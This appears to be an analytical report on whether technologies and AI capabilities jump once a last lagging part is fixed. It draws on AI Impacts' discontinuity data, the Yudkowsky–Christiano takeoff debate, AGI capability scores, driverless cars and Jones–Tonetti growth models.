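The 1919 transatlantic flight is the clearest case of a lagging part. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the trend in crossing speeds until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wrights' 1903 machine could do about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes' lead in speed kept growing while they lacked the range to cross, so the jump was larger when they finally could.

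Missiles also had to wait for range, but for them range and speed are linked. A missile that coasts for most of its flight goes furthest when it climbs at 45 degrees. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its average speed over the ground is then

v = √(g × R / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the range. For 1,600 miles this gives about 7,000 knots, so the first missile able to cross the Atlantic had to be many times faster than any aeroplane. By the same formula, a rocket with a range of 200 miles averages about 2,500 knots. Such a rocket would also have been far faster than an airliner, but it couldn't enter the contest because it would have come down in the sea.

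The telegraph already worked on land by 1858, but crossing the Atlantic required a cable that could survive on the ocean floor. The first transatlantic cable lasted only about a month, and replacing it took eight years, mostly because the project lacked support. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts and kept raising money for them, so persistence may have mattered as much as engineering.

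Nuclear weapons are a less clear example of a jump that came from fixing the last part. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with slightly too little fails instead of being slightly weaker. But physicists had only recently discovered fission, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. It is hard to identify one missing part that had held up the project while the others were ready.

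The other five events show little sign of a single lagging part. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a gun with a small payload and poor accuracy. The bridge's designers used a new theory that allowed a much thinner structure, and the stretch of water was unusually valuable to span. The superconductor came a year after physicists found a surprising new family of materials. Egyptians went from a 13-metre record to a 62.5-metre pyramid, and Grace doesn't try to settle why.

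Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* because he thought a giant ship would be good. It never filled its holds, and when it hit a rock, no American dry dock could take it for repairs. Shipping gained little from this jump in ship size because traffic and docks had not grown to match.

That leaves four events that plausibly came from fixing a lagging part, and nuclear weapons as a partial case. All four involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a machine or message counts only if it reaches the other side. They show how a threshold can make a trend jump, but they're weak evidence about how many other technologies have a threshold.

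### What the count leaves out

AI Impacts deliberately searched for jumps, so its researchers treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They asked for suggestions online, offered a bounty for good ones and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. They collected about ninety candidates and still had around fifty that they hadn't finished examining.

A bigger problem for this question is that AI Impacts deals separately with measures that start at zero, as a composite capability does on the day its last part becomes good enough. The separate treatment makes sense for something like a new brand of scooter, because the first one built takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. But the study's airspeed records begin in 1903, and the Wrights' first flight doesn't count as a jump. The only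 jump of more than ten years in those records came in 1956, with a flight by the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet.

AI Impacts argues that the study misses little of importance this way, because a new ability that matters should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking. Aeroplanes did produce such a jump, but only 16 years after they first flew. The study can therefore record a new capability late, when it overtakes an older way of doing the same job, rather than when its parts first came together.

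The researchers also didn't record how ready each part was beforehand. We can use their list to estimate roughly what share of jumps came from fixing the last part, but not how often fixing the last part led to a jump, because a fix that changed little would have had almost no chance of being listed.

Jumps may also be the wrong thing to count, because the argument is that progress becomes fast once only one part is left to fix, and progress can speed up without a jump. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, though the study found no clear jump. Sharp changes of pace occurred in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those trends, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump, so a jump may often be the start of a faster period. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking.

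We would also expect trends that depend on more parts to be smoother, because gains in different parts average out. For example, the energy in a fuel might jump more than the power of an engine, and engine power more than the top speed of a car. Grace raises this possibility but notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics weren't especially jumpy.

### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for technologies with jumps by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list, including candles, condoms, radar and roller coasters. He read about each one and judged whether its history contained a jump. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and no for 18.

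Sempere rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, or 8% of the technologies. AI Impacts' own figure of 32% is higher, as one would expect from its choice of cases, but it is a share of trends, not technologies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

His sample also includes capabilities that started from nothing. He counts the Wrights' flight as a big jump, as well as the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that made many genetic tests possible.

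Sempere covered more technologies, but his evidence is weaker because he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had also studied, he thought seven had plausibly had a big jump, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. He also listed a transistor design from 1959 as a possible big jump, yet the cost of computing fell at much the same pace before and after it.

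Several of the big jumps owe at least as much to spending as to fixing a missing part. Governments funded rapid work on radar during the Second World War, on Germany's V-2 rocket and on spaceflight during the space race. So if between a tenth and a quarter of technologies jump at some point, the share that jump because someone fixed the last part is smaller.

### The missing gear

A dispute about AI prompted these counts. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that general intelligence may be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". His evidence is the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brain anatomy and share about 95% of their DNA.

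He adds that this only "lightly suggests" a threshold. The two species diverged long enough ago for many separate improvements to add up. Each change also has to be useful when it appears, so evolution can't preserve a nearly complete but useless system until the last part arrives.

Engineers can build up such a reserve, and in 2008 Yudkowsky thought they had. Computers had become very fast, but nobody knew how to make them think, so he thought a good theory of AI might cause a sudden jump in capability. In this report's terms, theory was the single lagging part and the fast computers were the overhang.

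The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear, a last piece that can be small and still make a huge difference, from a "secret sauce", a last piece that is a major breakthrough. The entry describes Yudkowsky's writings as ambiguous about which of the two he expects.

In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not perform 95% as well as one with all 20 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that the Wrights' prototypes before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

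A nuclear chain reaction is his most extreme example. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% change in that average therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

### A worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposing case in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as inheriting the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of a powerful technology to come first and do much of the same work. He argues that if a company can raise the money for an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that could only transform the world, and profited from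 it.

He thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. An engineer who wanted an animal that could make technology would have worked on that ability from the start and produced many mediocre versions along the way.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason for smooth progress. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to do so would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump while value for money would hardly change.

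Some of the historical data fit this explanation. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in power per dollar. Counting the less robust jumps, trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all the other trends averaged 0.7. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

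The gun example also assumes that makers know where the threshold is, a point *Missing gear for intelligence* raises in a note. Nobody will spend a hundred times as much to reach 500 metres a second unless they know that something special happens at that speed. Similarly, if nobody knows which part of a capability is missing, it is hard to direct money towards it.

### Facts and measures

If the missing-gear argument is right, early systems for a composite capability will do almost none of the job for a long time, and then a system will do most of it soon after the last part is ready. Gradualists instead expect a series of poor versions that each do more of the job than the last, perhaps with people or expensive substitutes covering for the weak part. Christiano's forecast for AI is that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He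 has put the chance that this is wrong at about 30%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's factual disagreement is about how well a system works with one part missing. Yudkowsky's examples follow the strict weakest-link rule, while Christiano expects designers to find versions with a higher elasticity of substitution, in which the strong parts partly make up for the weak one.

The chimpanzee dispute depends on the same question. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a critic of Christiano asks whether other species lack the beginnings of culture because evolution happened not to produce them, though they would have been useful, or because culture is of little use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human. Engineers could build useful partial versions in the first case, but may find them of little use in the second.

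Christiano expects bigger jumps in technologies that people have spent little on, which would fit the Wrights' flight in 1903. He predicts smoother progress for AI because companies will spend heavily on it. A good test would be a technology with both a threshold and heavy funding. The 1919 transatlantic flight comes close, since the jump happened even though governments had spent heavily on aircraft during the war. But they were paying for military aircraft, and a gradualist could say that hardly anyone had been paying for speed across the Atlantic.

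In other cases, the two sides would agree once they had chosen a measure. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, this was two thousand years ahead of the trend, but a ship would still have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to limit AI's effect on the world economy, keeping it on trend until very late, so smooth economic growth would not count against his view, even if a gradualist considered it the measure that matters.

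Either side could cite the missile of 1957 as evidence. It raised the speed of the fastest weapon to cross the Atlantic by the equivalent of five centuries of progress at the earlier rate, although rockets themselves may have been improving step by step. Grace points out that someone watching the speeds of both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster and the width of the ocean determined how fast a rocket would be going when it first got across.

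## Does the argument describe progress in AI?

Researchers can track an AI system's abilities separately, much as an observer in the 1950s could have tracked the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes. They find large differences. At the end of 2025, the best models could do very hard mathematics but still struggled with fairly simple visual puzzles and with running a vending machine. People call this unevenness jaggedness, after the "jagged frontier" that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work, and his co-authors described in 2023.

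Jaggedness could matter at two levels. A few weak abilities may keep an AI system from doing a whole job, however strong it is otherwise. And the jobs that AI can't do may keep the economy from growing much faster, however good AI becomes at the rest.

### When one gap stops the job

In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that even slight jaggedness can stop a very capable system from automating a task. Some of the bottlenecks he describes are weak abilities. Models of the time couldn't read medical scans well enough to replace doctors, and they still made things up occasionally, so they couldn't automate tasks where every answer had to be right. Other bottlenecks lie outside the AI. Even if AI found promising drugs ten times faster, researchers would still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, treat them and wait for the results.

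His most detailed case is a set of Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies on a question. Researchers had GPT-4.1 reproduce and update 12 of them in two days, which would take people about 12 years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to be involved because of them.

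Mollick presents this as a bottleneck, but it also shows that a weak part may reduce the benefit only slightly. Under the strict weakest-link rule, a system that couldn't access some of the data would have produced nothing. Here a person could do the missing part, as a driver does for a navigation computer, and nearly all the saving remained.

Mollick borrows Hughes's term, reverse salient, for a weakness that holds a system back until AI companies concentrate on it. His example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025. For over a year, chatbots had been able to summarise a book and plan a talk about it, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were rather dull. Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a single picture with the words spelled correctly, so the chatbots' skill at summarising became useful for presentations almost at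 once.

This is a small overhang, and it fits the argument well, though users couldn't yet edit the slides. But Mollick chose the example after the jump, and he doesn't say how many other fixes led to no jump. He advises people who want to know where AI is heading to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. He also expects little warning before a bottleneck breaks, which limits how much watching them can help.

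### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. They define AGI as AI that can match a well-educated adult in the range and level of its thinking skills. Their measure covers ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
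|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, released two years earlier, but no higher in long-term storage, retrieval or speed. It scored zero for storage because it couldn't keep learning from experience after training, so each session started afresh. Several of its other abilities also lagged. Two were at the maximum, but four scored only 3 or 4. Later scores would show whether the gaps are closing, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave figures only for these two models.

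Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst components, yet they calculate their total by adding up points. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a lack of long-term memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) therefore recalculated the scores under stricter rules. GPT-5 gets 58% with the plain average (he rounds slightly differently) and 0% with the harmonic mean. His preferred measure, which averages the results of the rules between those two, gives 24%.

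The choice of averaging rule also affects how important an improvement looks. If GPT-5's storage score had risen from 0 to 3 with nothing else changed, the plain average would have risen from 57% to 60%, and the harmonic mean from 0% to 49%.

Neither figure describes the model's usefulness well. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems with no lasting memory, so the value of such a system was clearly above zero. But an assistant that forgets every conversation can't take over a job that depends on remembering what a client wanted last month. The harmonic mean is a better guide to that job than to the many separate tasks people use chatbots for.

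People also work around the weak abilities. A user can paste documents into a model's working memory to compensate for its lack of long-term memory, or connect it to a search engine so that it makes up fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Economists would call this substitution, and how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

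### Two experiments with memory

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested one workaround by giving ten models long tasks with and without a notepad for recording what they had done. The notepad didn't make any of the models more reliable. Writing notes used up some of the steps a model could take, and rereading the growing list took up space in its working memory.

Another way of preserving earlier work greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In May 2026 the best models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out by September, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes from turn to turn. When the system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning, the model scored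 98.6% at the same effort setting and 99.9% at its best setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

This is unusually clean evidence for the converse half of the argument, because the model was the same in both set-ups and only its access to earlier work changed. The results at different effort settings support the same reading. When the model had only its notes, increasing effort from low to maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, so extra reasoning could partly make up for the missing memory. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it already scored 98.0% at low effort.

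The jump depended on the other abilities already being good enough. Nobody reported how GPT-5.5 would have done with its reasoning preserved, but a model that misunderstands a game gains little from remembering its earlier reasoning. The fix was also narrower than long-term memory, because, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary, points out, what Astra learns in a run disappears when the run ends. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs lack.

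### Mathematics far ahead

AI performance in mathematics meanwhile rose past the top of the ten-point scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

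These results refute the feasibility claim, at least as a general rule for AI. If no ability could improve until the others did, models couldn't have gone from 4 points in mathematics to solving long-standing open problems while their lasting memory hardly improved. The results also contradict the premise that no part gets far ahead of the rest. Mathematics probably advanced faster partly because software can check many answers automatically, so developers can easily train and test a model on it without waiting for its other abilities to improve. According to Mollick, companies also concentrated on mathematics once it became an obvious weakness.

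The claim about usefulness holds, but more narrowly than the slogan about weakest links suggests. A proof is valuable on its own and requires only some of the ten abilities, but skill at writing proofs adds little to a job that AI can't otherwise do. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a strong ability limited by a weak one. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. Their reasoning was good enough to beat most people, but they couldn't apply it to puzzles they didn't see well.

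### Driverless cars

A self-driving car needs many abilities to be reliable at once. It has to recognise pedestrians, predict what other drivers will do, cope with roadworks and rain, and detect when its own judgments are unreliable. A failure in any of these can cause a crash, and human drivers are a high standard to match, since American roads see roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven.

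Suppose a car depends on ten abilities, and each causes a dangerous failure once in 100,000 miles. Together they cause one every 10,000 miles. Perfecting one ability would only raise that to about 11,000 miles. But if engineers have already made nine of them a hundred times more reliable, the car fails about once in 92,000 miles, and making the tenth a hundred times more reliable too reduces that to once in a million miles. This last improvement makes the car about eleven times safer, even though all ten abilities improved by the same factor.

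In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, cites the twenty-odd years since then as an example of how weak links slow a transformation. Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and, under the name Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas.

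Waymo reports that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That level of safety had to come before rapid expansion, since one bad accident can end a service. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped paying for the project.

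Waymo's fortyfold rise in rides came partly from buying more cars and winning permission to operate in more places, so it doesn't measure how much the driving improved. Waymo also made the problem easier by choosing cities that it had mapped in detail and employing people who advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Because much of the recent growth may have come from money and permits, the argument fits the slow phase better than the fast one.

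### What infinite software would be worth

The economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, which they treat as a large set of tasks, each performed by either people or machines. The tasks combine through the CES rule with an elasticity well below 1, so the tasks that neither people nor machines can do cheaply hold down total output.

They start with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stays the same. If s is the share of GDP that the economy now spends on those tasks and σ is the elasticity, then

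New GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. The table gives the formula's results for larger shares and other elasticities.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
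| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

In the March 2026 version, cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, makes up an estimated third of GDP. Jones assumes half in a later article. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the article's result, a 19% rise in GDP from replacing all cognitive labour. This figure matches the formula at an elasticity of 0.2.

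The figures look surprisingly low because they measure only the effect of doing today's tasks with unlimited productivity. Software that designs a better battery or robot would also improve other tasks, and the formula leaves this out. The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists know only roughly. At an elasticity of 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which is hard to believe.

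### A slow explosion

The full model adds the missing effect of automation on ideas: automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and allow more automation. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They set its speed from American history and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most growth came from moving more tasks to machines rather than from improving machines on the tasks they already had. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened, even though the machines would have kept improving.

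That last result strongly supports the argument if the data are right, but the data are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year. When they halve its estimates of the pace of automation, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and annual growth per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In slides from May 2026, which have newer figures, Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March version, income in this future becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.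 Infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, such as land or energy.

The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, more than twice the rate the United States has averaged since 1870, so the real economy didn't start on that path. Jones and Tonetti regard their two futures as extremes and expect something in between.

In the slower future, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or always leave 3% to people. The two cases diverge only as the last tasks approach. As in the video-call example, but on a much larger scale, a forecaster watching GDP could not tell whether growth was about to accelerate or stall.

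Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may make the harms arrive sooner. Jones points out that damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. For example, a criminal with a superhuman hacking system could disrupt a bank by breaking just one of the things it depends on, such as its software, staff, power supply or customers' trust.

### O-ring automation

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's rule to a single job. Output depends on the qualities of the worker's tasks multiplied together, and the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among those tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well.

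Suppose a job has four tasks, a worker spends two hours on each, and the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. The day's output is worth $100, and its value is proportional to the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, making each a third better. The output is then worth 100 × (4/3)³, or about $237. Even if the machine did its task half as well, the output would be worth about $119.

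With two machines, the remaining tasks get four hours each and the output is worth $400. If a machine costs $140 a day, buying one leaves the employer with $97, less than the original $100, but buying two leaves $120. An employer might therefore automate nothing for years while machines slowly get cheaper, then automate several tasks at once. This is a second way that sudden change can happen, and it doesn't require a last missing part to arrive.

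Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise a worker's income, because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They think that common measures of the threat to jobs, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate the losses when tasks depend on each other. Jones's example is radiologists, who do other things besides reading scans. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more of them and their pay has risen. This is only suggestive, since radiologists would also have done well if demand for scans had grown or if the AI had not been good enough. Workers are no longer protected once machines can do all the tasks in their job, as with driving a taxi.

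### How soon will the remaining tasks go?

Most critics of Jones and Tonetti accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will stay weak for as long as the model assumes.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to an earlier version of the model, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. He objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed pattern. But companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back, as Rosenberg found in machine shops. Coey also notes that the model does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or "digital workers" whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. It also assumes that a machine either replaces a person at a task or doesn't help at all, although people often use AI to do a task better themselves.

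He doesn't calculate how much any of this would change the result, and he quotes economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. His best point is probably that companies can direct their effort, because image generation and mathematics both improved quickly once companies concentrated on them. But a company can direct effort only at tasks where it knows how to make progress, and brain emulation, for example, has had the same obvious bottleneck for forty years.

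On his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may go on doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than humans by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this at the end of this decade, and he reads the slow version of the model as implying the 2040s or later.

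Whether the argument describes AI depends mainly on whether tasks are automated one at a time. In the past they were, because a machine built for one task, such as a combine harvester, did not help with unrelated ones, such as connecting telephone calls. McCluskey thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to another. If he is right, a single advance can improve hundreds of weak links together, and a century of data on separate machines is little help in predicting the next decade. The elasticity would then matter much less, because few tasks would still need people. McCluskey expects other limits, such as the supply of energy, to replace those tasks.

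The record of the past year supports his view for work at a computer, but not yet for physical work. He believes that robots now mainly need more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. But robots still can't do most manual jobs, and driverless cars took over ten years to go from impressive demonstrations to a widespread service. Fixing the hardware may be another problem that requires several parts to be reliable together.

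Economists also disagree among themselves. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts of growth and employment differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. So two forecasters could agree on the date of every technical advance and still predict very different growth, presumably in part because they have different views about weak links.

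### What the forecasters missed

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

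These errors don't show that anyone used bottleneck reasoning, although it would lead people to expect slow progress until the last part is ready. The FrontierMath forecast concerned a single ability, and the argument gives no reason to expect slow improvement in one ability unless it depends on others that are stuck. Forecasters may have extended an old trend, or avoided extreme numbers for fear of looking foolish.

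Revenue is a better test because customers pay for the work AI can do, which its weak abilities limit. Revenue grew faster than expected, which suggests that people found ways round the gaps, as the Cochrane team did. But this growth doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti. A hundred billion dollars is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and their slow forecast allows for a very successful AI industry in an economy that grows at nearly its usual rate.

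Some forecasters reasoned explicitly from bottlenecks and reached opposite conclusions. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post from November 2025, lists six problems, including continual learning, reliability and generalisation. It claims that language models had made no progress on any of them and that AGI was therefore far off. A month earlier, Khoja and Hiscott had gone through the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and concluded that only continual learning needed a breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and that ordinary engineering would deal with the rest. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

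Both forecasts are based on the weakest parts and include continual learning among them. They differ on how hard those parts are to fix, which the weakest-link rule doesn't tell us. So far the pessimistic list has proved less accurate. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game shows at least some progress on generalisation. But neither forecast has reached its deadline, and continual learning remains unsolved.

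Even specialists can misidentify the bottleneck. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to solve a new game. But in the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels.

A test of whether bottleneck reasoning makes forecasts too cautious would have to compare how people who used it and people who extended trends answered the same questions. It would also have to score forecasts about single abilities separately from forecasts about whole jobs. If the bottleneck reasoners did worse only on single abilities, they probably applied the idea where it doesn't apply. If they also did worse on whole jobs, they either overlooked substitutes for the weak parts or underestimated how fast those parts would improve.
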